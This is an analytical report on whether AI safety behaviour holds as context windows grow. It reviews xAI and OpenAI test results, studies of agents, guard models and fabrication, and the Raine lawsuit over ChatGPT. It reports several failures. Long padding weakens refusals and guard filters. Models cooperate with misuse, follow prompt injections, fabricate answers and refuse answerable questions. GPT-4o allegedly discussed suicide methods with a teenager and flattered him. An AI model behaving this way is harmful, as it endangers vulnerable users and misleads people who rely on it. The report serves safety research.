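| Harmful requests answered after a jailbreak by the user | 0% | 1% |
| Malicious agent tasks accepted (AgentHarm) | 8% | 30% |
| Prompt injections that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 0% | 33% |
| Hacking challenges solved (CyBench) | 30% | 53% |

Most of the chat tests must have been short. For Grok 4.20, xAI used several thousand harmful requests in six languages and a set of jailbreak templates, all single-turn. The longest conversations with a stated limit are in a persuasion game, which ends after 15 turns. Agent tests can run longer, but xAI does not report how much text was in the models' context windows. xAI also tested both models' knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, largely with self-contained questions.

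The near-perfect scores for Grok 4 Fast depend partly on where xAI puts its safety rules. In the API, xAI starts every conversation with a fixed passage reminding the model of its refusal policy. The company found that this greatly reduced harmful answers, and that a warning about jailbreaks also helped. In a separate test, a few lines telling the model to be truthful cut its rate of dishonest answers from 47% to 21% with reasoning, but only from 63% to 54% without reasoning.

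When a user fills the window, nearly two million tokens can come between those rules and the final request. The card does not report whether the rules still work at that distance, though outside researchers later tested Grok 4 Fast on long inputs. xAI also uses filters that screen requests before they reach the model and block some subjects, including biological and chemical weapons, but it does not say how much of a very long input the filters check.

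More context could also improve refusals. xAI writes that models often struggle to tell malicious intent from curiosity because they have so little information about the situation. If a user spends an hour discussing how to hurt a particular person, the earlier messages make the purpose of a vague later question much clearer. Tests at different input lengths might therefore show better refusals on some long inputs and worse ones on others, depending on whether the added text reveals anything about the user.

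The agent results for Grok 4.20 are more worrying for a product with a long window. The increase since Grok 4 Fast may partly reflect different safeguards, because xAI credited the earlier scores to its safety prompt and describes no such prompt in the agent tests of the later model. Even so, a third of prompt injections succeeded, and an agent that reads more outside text will probably meet more of them. If each attack had an independent one-in-three chance, an agent that encountered three would follow at least one in

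1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%

of sessions. Real attacks are not independent, since a model that resists one version of a trick may resist the next, but the risk still grows with the number of untrusted pages the agent opens.

xAI also ran an automated audit in which another program put Grok 4.20 under pressure in detailed scenarios. The model cooperated with misuse in 18% of the agent scenarios, and in 32% when the system prompt encouraged misuse. The second figure was 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the increase to the new model's better obedience to system prompts. Stronger instruction-following would presumably help a safety rule survive in a long window, but the same ability makes a malicious system prompt more effective.

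### The long-context specialists

Some start-ups now compete mainly on the size of the window. Refiant launched its Protea models in July 2026, led by one with a ten-million-token window. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) lists intended inputs such as a company's entire code base, a full archive of regulations or years of clinical trial data. Mirendil's Fern 0.1, from October, also has a claimed limit of up to ten million tokens.

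Subquadratic, which had announced a 12-million-token model in May, launched SubQ Savant on 2 December with a window of four million. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) explains how the company reached that length. Savant uses the content of tokens to select which ones to compare, instead of comparing every token with every other, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the input. Subquadratic calculates that, at four million tokens, each attention layer, where the model makes these comparisons, needs 575 times less computation than a standard one while reading the input. The company could therefore train Savant directly on sequences of several million tokens, whereas Meta had relied on Scout to extrapolate from shorter ones.

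Savant's main result at full length is 92.6% on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that require finding and combining information. It also scored 68% on LongBench V2, whose inputs range from 8,000 to two million tokens, leaving the upper half of the window untested. On AA-LCR, which requires reasoning across several documents, it scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other three tests in the company's quality table cover software engineering, financial analysis and science questions. None of the six tests measures refusals or resistance to prompt injection, although a company might not put such results in a table about quality.

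Savant's design is a particular reason to run safety tests at full length. If the model selects which parts of the input to consult, a safety rule at the start can influence an answer only if the model selects that rule or other text that carries its effect. The model might select the rule reliably, because a rule about weapons is relevant to a question about weapons, but an attacker might find wording that makes the rule seem irrelevant. RULER results can't show how reliably the model would select a safety rule, because RULER's questions specify what to look for, and nobody asks a model to look up its safety rules before it answers.

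Such a test would not take long. Savant starts its reply after 45 seconds at four million tokens, so sending 500 harmful requests one after another, each at the end of a full window, would mean waiting about six and a quarter hours. OpenAI could say that customers already had million-token models before GPT-4.1. Subquadratic has less precedent to rely on, and its own table shows no competitor's score beside the RULER result at four million tokens.

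### When users stretch the window themselves

Unlike the other recent models, Scout has weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that Meta lets people download. Anyone who has a model's weights can change its context window without asking or telling the developer. A company that hosts its model can rerun its tests when it raises the limit, but users of an open-weight model may raise it months after release, on thousands of computers and in versions the developer has never seen.

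An earlier Llama model shows how little is needed to extend a context window. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, an outside developer offers a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B extended to 64,000 tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Llama 3 8b 64k PoSE*, the developer used texts of only 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The method, PoSE, skips some position numbers during training so that the model gets used to large distances without reading long texts. After training, the developer changed the base of the position encoding to two million, "to potentially further extend the context past 64k".

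The same page repeats Meta's description of the original, including the claim that Meta "took great care to optimize helpfulness and safety". Meta wrote that about the models it released, before someone else retrained one and changed its position encoding. A reader could easily take it as an assurance about the extended version. The same problem arises with other copies, such as Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a repackaged model. It lists "moderate or lower" risk for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with the last two ratings marked as inferred. Those ratings can't cover changes that later users make to the context window.

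Sometimes the original developer supplies the instructions for extending a model's context window. Alibaba explains how to extend a Qwen model's window fourfold by changing only its settings, and warns that the model may then perform worse on short texts. A developer that publishes such instructions knows which modification people are likely to make. Before release, it could run its safety tests on the extended model as well as the original and publish both sets of scores.

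Meta's engineers compressed Llama 3.1 405B to run it more efficiently, storing many of its numbers less precisely. They found that the model could occasionally produce corrupted answers while still scoring high on standard tests. To make these rare faults easier to see, they compared quality scores for 100,000 responses from the original and compressed versions. The same comparison would work for a model with an extended context window, using safety scores instead of quality scores. But the version people download can still differ from the one tested. In the model card reproduced in NVIDIA's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta notes that it offers compressed versions of Llama 4 but ran all its reported tests on the uncompressed ones.

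Longer windows probably add little to the danger from people who set out to misuse an open model, because those people can already train it to stop refusing or run it without Llama Guard, the separate model Meta supplies to filter inputs and outputs. The most exposed users are those who extend a model's window for legitimate reasons, such as hospitals searching long patient records, and assume that its safeguards still work.

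Open weights also make independent testing easier. The LongSafety researchers could retrain Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model and measure safety at intervals during training, which they could not have done with a model available only through an API. Others can repeat this at any length their computers can handle. A developer could help them by stating the longest input in its own safety tests, so that anyone using longer inputs knows the published results no longer apply.

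## Experiments on whether safe behaviour holds as inputs grow

Outside researchers have run some of the tests across different input lengths that are missing from the system cards. Research since 2024 has found that longer inputs can make a model's safeguards easier to defeat. *LongSafety* noted this problem and offered training examples to counter it. But most people who fill a context window are working with a long document or on a long task, not attacking the model. They need to know whether a model that refuses, warns or admits ignorance on a short input still does so on a long one.

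### Agents with padded tasks

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested whether agents still behave safely as their inputs grow. They used AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks in eight categories such as fraud and disinformation. Each task requires the agent to call several tools in the right order. The tools are simulated, so no post or email goes out. The agent earns a score for the steps it completes, and a second model judges from the transcript whether the agent refused. The team also ran similar harmless tasks for comparison.

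They then lengthened the prompts with four kinds of padding: random tokens, passages of fiction, encyclopaedia and textbook passages on the task's general subject, and descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. The padding ran from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, or up to 800,000 for one model, and came before or after the task description. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

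| Model | Advertised window | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 million | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and reached zero at 200,000 | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by about 10 points | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit |
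| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, with no longer runs | Stayed very high |

The range for Grok 4 Fast is wide because the paper gives two figures. According to the abstract, refusals fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but according to the discussion of results, they fell by half. Either way, the model refused far less often than it did without padding. xAI's own model card had reported that Grok 4 Fast accepted only 8% of AgentHarm's malicious tasks, but the card did not give an input length.

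Grok 4 Fast's performance declined within the first 5% of its advertised window. GPT-4.1 nano's performance declined more gradually, but its refusal rate did not follow a steady trend. It refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, although its performance had declined further. A tester who stopped at 200,000 tokens would have concluded that the model becomes more cautious as the input grows.

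The kind of padding also affected GPT-4.1 nano, which completed the most harmful work when the padding was fiction, followed by text on the task's subject, random tokens and finally other tasks. The results in the table, which come from random tokens, therefore probably overstate how much a long novel or report would disrupt this model. The kind of padding made little difference to Grok 4 Fast, whose scores with different padding converged between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

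Padding after the task did more damage than padding before it. The team attributes this to models finding it easier to follow a task description that is close to the point where they start work. Agents in real use often face the harder arrangement, with the user's instructions at the start and a growing number of files and tool results after them, unless compaction has replaced the early part with a summary. However, most of this material is related to the task, unlike the random tokens used as padding.

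### When failure looks like safety

An agent may score low on a harmful task because it refused, or because it tried and lost track of what it was doing. A developer who looked only at completed harm would count both as safe behaviour. But the agent's confusion offers poor protection, since it would disappear as soon as the model got better at handling long inputs.

Hadeliya and colleagues took three steps to separate inability from refusal. They used the easiest version of each task, which included step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. Every model could solve this version without padding. They scored refusals separately from completed steps. They also gave the agents harmless tasks, where a fall in the score is much more likely to reflect a loss of ability.

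Their figures for GPT-4.1 nano allow a rough check on how much each cause contributed. At 200,000 tokens, the share of harmful tasks that the model did not refuse had fallen from about 95% to about 60%. If nothing else had changed, its harm score would have dropped to

0.60 ÷ 0.95 = 63%

of the original. Its score on harmless tasks had halved, and if its ability on harmful tasks fell equally, the harm score would drop to

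0.63 × 0.5 = 32%

of the original. The team measured a threefold fall, which is almost the same. The estimate is crude because AgentHarm gives credit for steps completed before a refusal, and because some of the failures on harmless tasks may themselves be refusals. Still, it suggests that loss of ability reduced the harm at least as much as refusal did.

Grok 4 Fast refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so the weaker refusals had little practical effect. A model that could still do the tasks as its refusals weakened would be more dangerous. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to this. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and scored higher on harmful tasks. The effect was small, but it is more relevant to safety than Grok 4 Fast's much larger drop in performance.

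Refusals can be misleading too. The team suspects that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals on long inputs, and Grok 4 Fast also refused some harmless tasks. If a model declines a harmful task because it can't find the instructions, a judge that looks for refusals may still score the response as safe.

Agents also sometimes refused late, after calling at least one tool. These late refusals were a small share of all refusals, but the share grew with the length of the padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. In a real system, an agent could already have collected someone's personal data by the time it refused.

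Several features of the study make its exact percentages less reliable. The main results come from 44 easy tasks, repeated at least three times. GPT-4.1 nano judged the transcripts of three of the four models, including its own. The team accessed some of the models through a reseller, so a filter added along the way could have caused some refusals. The team lacked the money to test Claude models or to run GPT-5 on harmless tasks with more than 10,000 tokens of padding.

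A multiple-choice test can separate inability from unsafe behaviour more directly. *LongSafety* introduces LongSafetyBench, a set of 1,000 questions averaging 41,900 tokens. A typical question has four answers, which represent misunderstanding the task, failing to find the relevant information, identifying the danger but responding unsafely, and responding safely. With inputs capped at 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B identified the danger in 63% of questions and chose the safe answer in 43%. It therefore identified the danger but chose an unsafe response in about 20% of questions, and misunderstood the task or missed the relevant information in the other 37%. Nearly two-thirds of its failures were thus failures of understanding or search, which a single safety score of 43% would not show. The drawback of this format is that choosing a safe answer from a list is easier than writing one.

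### Guard models on long inputs

Many products add a guard model, which labels the user's input or the main model's reply as safe or unsafe. Developers train and test guard models almost entirely on short text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) examined how guard models perform on longer text.

The experiment covered 15 guard models, counting the strict and lenient settings of two models separately. Each input was a short passage that existing benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe, surrounded by neutral Wikipedia text to bring the total to between 256 and 32,768 words (about 44,000 tokens). Since the added text is harmless, the input's correct label is the same at every length.

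From the shortest inputs to the longest, the share of unsafe passages that the guard models caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while their accuracy on safe passages fell by only 1.3 points. The smaller drop is weak evidence that the models still work on long inputs, because a model that labels everything safe is right about every safe passage. ShieldGemma-9B, a guard model from Google, labelled every passage safe on inputs of 16,384 words or more. A company that monitored only false alarms might think its filter had improved on long documents.

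A few guard models also failed by producing outputs that were not valid labels. At the longest length, this was true of about 40% of WildGuard-7B's outputs. Chen and colleagues counted these as errors, which explains why the model's accuracy on safe passages fell by 27 points while most other models' accuracy held steady or rose.

Adding neutral text makes the input longer, but it also makes the unsafe passage a smaller part of it. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of a 256-word input but only 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. To separate the effect of length from this dilution, the team made a second set of inputs from repeated copies of the unsafe passage alone, so the text is entirely unsafe at every length.

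| Input | Caught at 256 words | Caught at 32,768 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe passage in neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Copies of the unsafe passage throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

If length alone accounts for 17.9 points of the loss, dilution accounts for the other 33.0, or about 65% of the total. This split is approximate because an input full of copies gives the guard model many chances to detect the passage, which may hide some of the effect of length.

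The team confirmed the role of dilution by looking inside six of the guard models. As neutral text grew from 256 to 32,768 words in total, the attention reaching the unsafe passage when the models made their decision fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. On inputs of about 8,000 words or more, the six models caught 48% of unsafe passages. They caught 70% when the team hid everything except the unsafe passage and the standard formatting. When the team instead kept an equally short piece of neutral text, the models flagged only 24%, so shortening the input helped only if the unsafe passage remained.

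Detection by the same six models also fell in other kinds of surrounding text, by 41 points in real chat logs, 35 in computer code and 33 in Chinese text. Detection by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell less, from 84% of unsafe passages at the shortest length to 69% at the longest.

A guard model can fail on inputs far shorter than the main model's window. Llama Guard 4, which is based on Llama 4 Scout, caught 55.5% of unsafe passages at 256 words and 7.3% at 32,768. The longest test would fill less than 0.5% of Scout's ten-million-token window. If a company uses Scout to read long archives and Llama Guard 4 to screen them, the guard model may stop working while the window is still almost empty. Extending the main model's window does not extend the guard model's range, so a safety test of the main model alone would miss the problem.

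The size of the gap depends on how a product uses its filter. A guard model that reads only the reply usually has a short text to check, however long the input was. The study covers guard models that anyone can download, and the large labs' own filters may process long inputs differently.

One remedy is to cut a long input into pieces, check each piece separately and flag the whole input if any piece looks unsafe. Chen and colleagues tried pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the input's length and type. On the longest inputs, this raised the six guard models' average F1 score for unsafe content from 40 to 79. Across all lengths, however, the share of safe content wrongly flagged rose from 16.9% to 29.4%.

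False alarms become a bigger problem as the window grows, because every extra piece is another chance for a mistake. A million tokens, or about 750,000 words, makes roughly 2,930 pieces of 256 words. Even if the guard model wrongly flagged only one piece in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag

1 − 0.999^2930 ≈ 95%

of completely harmless inputs of that length. A company would need a second check on the flagged pieces, or a guard model that could judge them in context. Checking pieces separately also removes the surrounding text that can reveal what a user intends.

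### Questions the documents can't answer

People often use long context windows to ask questions about documents, and the safe response is sometimes to say that the documents don't contain the answer. For example, a doctor who asks about a patient's allergy needs to be told if the records don't mention it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured how often models invent an answer in such cases. Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open-weight models on documents generated from a database, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions were about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, and others were about details missing from a particular document.

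The test covered all 35 models with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000. The table gives fabrication rates for six of them, at whichever settings produced the fewest fabrications.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
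| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |

Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, fabrication rose in 19 of the 26 models and fell in seven. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more there than at 32,000, and none kept its fabrication rate below 10%. But some of the increases were tiny, and the choice of model mattered more than length. Qwen3 Next fabricated far less at 200,000 tokens than Scout did at 32,000.

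Less fabrication did not always mean better behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B invented fewer answers at 128,000 tokens, but its overall accuracy dropped from 54% to 44%. Testing at only one extra length can also mislead. GLM 4.7 did better at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but at 200,000 it invented answers to almost half of the trap questions.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, got a different result with newer commercial models. He tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on inputs of up to about 512,000 tokens, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on inputs of up to about 128,000. The text was an encyclopaedia of an invented universe with 8,780 entries, generated by a program so that no model could have seen it in training. The models invented no facts in 5,760 answers to questions about information missing from the text. They also rarely agreed with a false statement in the question.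 The highest rate for any combination of model, length and text format was 8.3%, or five answers out of 60.

This is the clearest finding of no deterioration in any of these studies, but as the text grew, the models also increasingly declined to answer questions that contained a false statement, even though the text held the correct fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 0% of these questions at the shortest length and 90% at 128,000 tokens, while Sonnet 5 rose from 15% to 79% at 512,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 35% at 256,000 tokens and then fell to 25%. Eliav acknowledges that a model could score zero for invented answers either by checking the text and finding nothing or by giving up.

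The same confusion affected questions that did have an answer. In one text format, three-quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers at 512,000 tokens were statements that it had too little information. Such a statement is better than a confident made-up answer, particularly in medicine or law. But this pattern also means that a refusal rate measured only on harmful requests could rise with input length because the model had become less able to answer anything.

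Longer inputs in such tests usually come with new questions, which may happen to be harder. To control for this, Eliav also asked the same 20 questions at every length, and refusals still rose as inputs grew.

The difference from Roig's results probably comes more from the tests than from the age of the models, since the two Qwen models in the newer study didn't invent anything either. The newer study's encyclopaedia lists the same few facts for every entry of a given type, which may make a missing fact easy to recognise. The open-weight models were also asked about people and things that did not appear in the documents at all. Neither result can be generalised to all questions about documents.

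An input can also grow because a developer keeps adding rules. Eliav gave the same five models between 10 and 160 instructions for a short essay, such as words to avoid and a required closing sentence. Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. This doesn't mean that it ignored most of them. If a model followed each rule 96.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all 40 in

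0.965^40 ≈ 24%

of essays. The rules had nothing to do with safety, and a model might give a warning about weapons more weight than a banned word. But a company that puts dozens of safety instructions in a system prompt should expect the model to miss one now and then, even when the rest of the context window is empty.

### Is it the length or the subject?

The subject of a long document may influence a model's behaviour more than the document's length does. A benchmark from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, also called *LongSafety*, helps to separate the two effects. Each of its 1,543 cases pairs a document from the internet with a related risky request. The documents average 5,424 words, or about 7,200 tokens. The researchers tested 16 models in early 2025, most of them from 2024.

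All 16 models did worse with the document than with the request alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 89.9% safe responses to 77.7%, GPT-4o from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 74.2% to 13.4%. Part of the fall comes from the scoring. With a document, the model has to respond safely twice, once with the request before the text and once with it after. Without a document, it has to do so only once. Even if the document made no difference, two independent responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku would both be safe only

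0.899² = 81%

of the time. That would explain about nine points of its twelve-point fall. The two responses are probably not independent, so the real penalty is likely to be smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 55%, which leaves a fall of more than 40 points that the scoring can't explain.

The researchers then varied length and subject separately. To test length, they took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and built shorter versions from the paragraphs most relevant to the risk. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as they received more text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words of relevant text and hardly changed beyond that.

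The test of subject matter gave a similar result. With length held constant, four models gave safe responses least often when the document was relevant to the request. Random words and documents on other subjects reduced safe responses by less. A plausible reason is that a request to summarise or rewrite something looks like ordinary office work when the material is already in the prompt.

Guard models, by contrast, caught slightly more unsafe passages when the surrounding text was on a similar subject, by two to four points on average, Chen and colleagues found. Related text may help a guard model detect unsafe content while making a chat model more likely to help with a harmful request. Tests that use only random padding would miss both effects.

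LongSafetyBench offers some evidence that input length makes little difference to safety. The *LongSafety* team tested six small models with inputs capped at 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Four scored within two points of their original result at every cap, while Llama 3.2 3B lost about five points and Llama 3.1 8B gained six. However, the team cut the middle out of questions that exceeded the cap and left the others unchanged, so raising the cap had no effect on the many questions that already fitted. The results show that restoring the missing text did little harm, which is weaker evidence than a test that varied the length of every question would give.

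The same team also tested whether safety training on short examples carries over to long inputs. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on general long-document tasks plus either its long safety examples or the same questions and answers without the long text. The short version raised the model's score on LongSafetyBench from 43.2% to 50.4%, and the long version raised it to 54.5%. On both this model and Qwen2.5 7B, the short version produced a little over 60% of the long version's gain. Safety training on short examples therefore helps on long inputs, but in these two models it helped less than training on long examples.

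### How close the tests come to real use

Padding lengthens the input without changing the task, but it also makes these experiments unlike most real use. Users rarely send an agent 200,000 random tokens or hide one dangerous paragraph among encyclopaedia articles. In a real session, the earlier text may include the user's reasons, the model's statements about what it will do and the results of its work, all of which could make a refusal more or less likely. The studies that used natural text found smaller effects in some cases and larger ones in others, so the padding results can't be corrected by adjusting them all in one direction.

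A more serious limitation is that most of the inputs were far shorter than a million tokens. The Tsinghua documents would fill less than 1% of a million-token window, and the longest guard-model inputs about 4%. The agent tests mostly stopped at 200,000 tokens, and only GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, was tested up to 800,000. Several models' behaviour changed abruptly between one tested length and the next, so the results can't safely be extrapolated to the rest of the window.

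Most of the models in the 2024 and early 2025 benchmarks are also two or more generations old. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are much more recent, but already have successors. The study that tested them on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens measured honesty and included no harmful requests, so its results are weak evidence of whether either model would refuse to help with a crime at that length.

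Older results could be too pessimistic, because newer models handle long inputs far better. Retrieval scores, for example, jumped from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6. But better ability could also increase the danger. GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4 Fast did less harm with 200,000 tokens of padding partly because they could no longer complete the tasks. If a model stays competent at that length, only its refusals and filters can prevent harm.

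## Safeguards that weakened in long ChatGPT conversations

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and can be "less reliable in long interactions", where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules many messages later. The same day, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company.

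### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died on 11 April 2025. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, alleges he started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about suicidal thoughts within months. According to the complaint, the model GPT-4o discussed methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family find out and offered to draft a note. It also alleges his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

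Fortune (2025) reported that he had mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems had found 377 messages with self-harm content. The chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' accounts could be partly right, since a safeguard can work 100 times and still fail on other occasions.

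The case has moved slowly. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped it with 12 others that accuse ChatGPT of causing severe mental health harm (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August, another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). No trial or verdict had been reported by late 2026, so the allegations remain untested. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October.

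The Raines' lawyers treat the August statement as proof that OpenAI had hidden a known flaw. The company wrote that it had "learned over time" about the problem, which doesn't show whether it knew before April 2025. Whatever the court decides, the statement matters for safety testing because ChatGPT let people talk for hours, while the safety results OpenAI had published came mainly from much shorter exchanges.

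### From single requests to conversations

OpenAI was already changing its tests when it made the statement. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) explains that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests, so the set no longer showed whether a new model was safer. OpenAI therefore planned to replace it with Production Benchmarks, a set of harder conversations that resemble real use and include many rounds of messages. It had introduced these earlier with ChatGPT agent.

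Two days earlier, OpenAI had published scores for the same models on both sets in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models. The table gives the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Subject and test | GPT-4o | o4-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, standard set | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Self-harm intent, multi-turn set | 84.9% | 86.2% | 95.0% |
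| Self-harm instructions, multi-turn set | 73.5% | 90.1% | 91.0% |
| Violent wrongdoing, standard set | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Violent wrongdoing, multi-turn set | 63.3% | 84.5% | 81.7% |

The Raines' lawsuit relies on GPT-4o's score falling from 100% to 73.5%, PPC Land reported. But OpenAI also deliberately made the multi-turn set harder in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length. The drop also varied by subject, from 6 points for sexual content involving minors to 41 points for non-violent wrongdoing. The number of turns can't explain that spread unless the conversations on some subjects were much longer than on others.

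The standard set revealed too little to give a company choosing between these models a reason to avoid GPT-4o. On self-harm, the three models scored within half a point of each other, with GPT-4o tied for first. But on requests for self-harm instructions in the multi-turn set, GPT-4o came last by more than 16 points.

GPT-4o had been in use for almost 15 months by then, and OpenAI may well have tested it privately on long conversations. Edelson PC alleges that the company evaluated the model "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts", but the firm inferred this from what OpenAI published.

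### Long for a chat, short for a context window

OpenAI did not say in August how many messages or tokens make an interaction long. The Raine complaint allows a rough estimate, since it says that Adam sent more than 300 messages in a single day near the end of his life. If each message and its reply together came to 300 tokens, or about 225 words, a day's use would have been

300 × 300 = 90,000 tokens,

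or 9% of a million-token window. His messages may have been spread over many separate chats, in which case each would have been much shorter.

But he subscribed to ChatGPT's Plus plan, for which eWeek listed a window of 32,000 tokens in May 2025, not a million. At 300 tokens an exchange, a single chat would have filled that window after about 107 exchanges. ChatGPT would then presumably have had to drop or shorten the oldest messages, although he could still have scrolled up to read them.

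A safeguard could weaken over a long chat for two reasons. The model may still have the user's first mention of suicide in its context but give it too little weight among everything that followed, or the message may have dropped out of the context window. A longer window would remove the second problem but could make the first worse. OpenAI's hotline example fits either explanation, and the company's phrase about degrading safety training only loosely supports the first.

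In either case, the failures that OpenAI described could have happened in conversations that filled only a few percent of the context windows now on sale. They show that a developer can miss a serious problem at lengths that are easy to test and cost almost nothing to run, but they are not evidence of what happens at 800,000 tokens.

### Memory and emotional reliance

ChatGPT also had a memory feature, which, according to the complaint, stockpiled intimate personal details. This kind of memory carries information from earlier chats into new ones, so even a two-message chat can depend on months of history. A test that starts every conversation without stored details would miss how those details affect the model's replies.

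A person who returns every day may also come to depend on the chatbot. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o flattered Adam, agreed with him and presented itself as the one who understood him. OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that spring because the model had become sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users and praise them. A model that encourages dependence can do harm in a short chat, or in a long one where it never breaks a rule against giving self-harm instructions.

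The complaint also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on safeguards weakening: ChatGPT kept talking because OpenAI wanted it to. In May 2024, OpenAI published new guidelines telling ChatGPT to encourage users to seek support but not to "change or quit the conversation" when mental health came up. Previously, it was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm. The change could explain why ChatGPT stayed in the conversation, but not why it would give practical help with self-harm, since the guidelines still told it not to encourage or enable it.

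Moderation filters can fail separately from the model. Tech Policy Press's analysis of the original complaint cites the claim that OpenAI's moderation tool rated the self-harm risk of Adam's final photograph at 0%, even though months of earlier messages made its meaning plain. A filter that checks each item alone would make that mistake no matter how much of the conversation the main model could see.

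The Raines' lawyers told CNBC that they had tested several chatbots and found the problem worst in GPT-4o, especially on the paid plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. Paying subscribers had a context window at least four times as large as free users did, so the finding is consistent with an effect of context length. But the plans may also have differed in memory and other features, and the lawyers have an interest in the result.

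A tester could separate these causes by placing the same worrying message at the end of a long chat about homework and an equally long chat about loneliness. Because the chats are the same length, a difference in the responses would come from the subject and the relationship that had developed. The tester could then measure the effect of memory by sending the message in a new chat, with memory on and then off. Controlled studies with documents have found that related text can weaken safeguards more than unrelated text of the same length, so the two long chats might well give different results. OpenAI's later reports on its repairs include no such comparison.

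### The October 2025 update

ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions. In the weeks after the August statement, OpenAI also began moving sensitive parts of conversations to a different model. It had found that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently, so it planned to use them when its system detected acute distress. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes this routing as already in operation, with many users switched to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. Routing can help when the first model is handling a conversation badly, provided the system detects the distress. But a user may then get replies from two models in one chat, and testing each model alone would not cover the switch between them.

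The larger repair was a new version of GPT-5 Instant, released on 3 October. OpenAI reported the results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped to write ideal answers, define good responses and rate the model's responses. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Such conversations are too rare for ordinary traffic to give a reliable measure of how the model handles them, so OpenAI also built tests from especially difficult cases.

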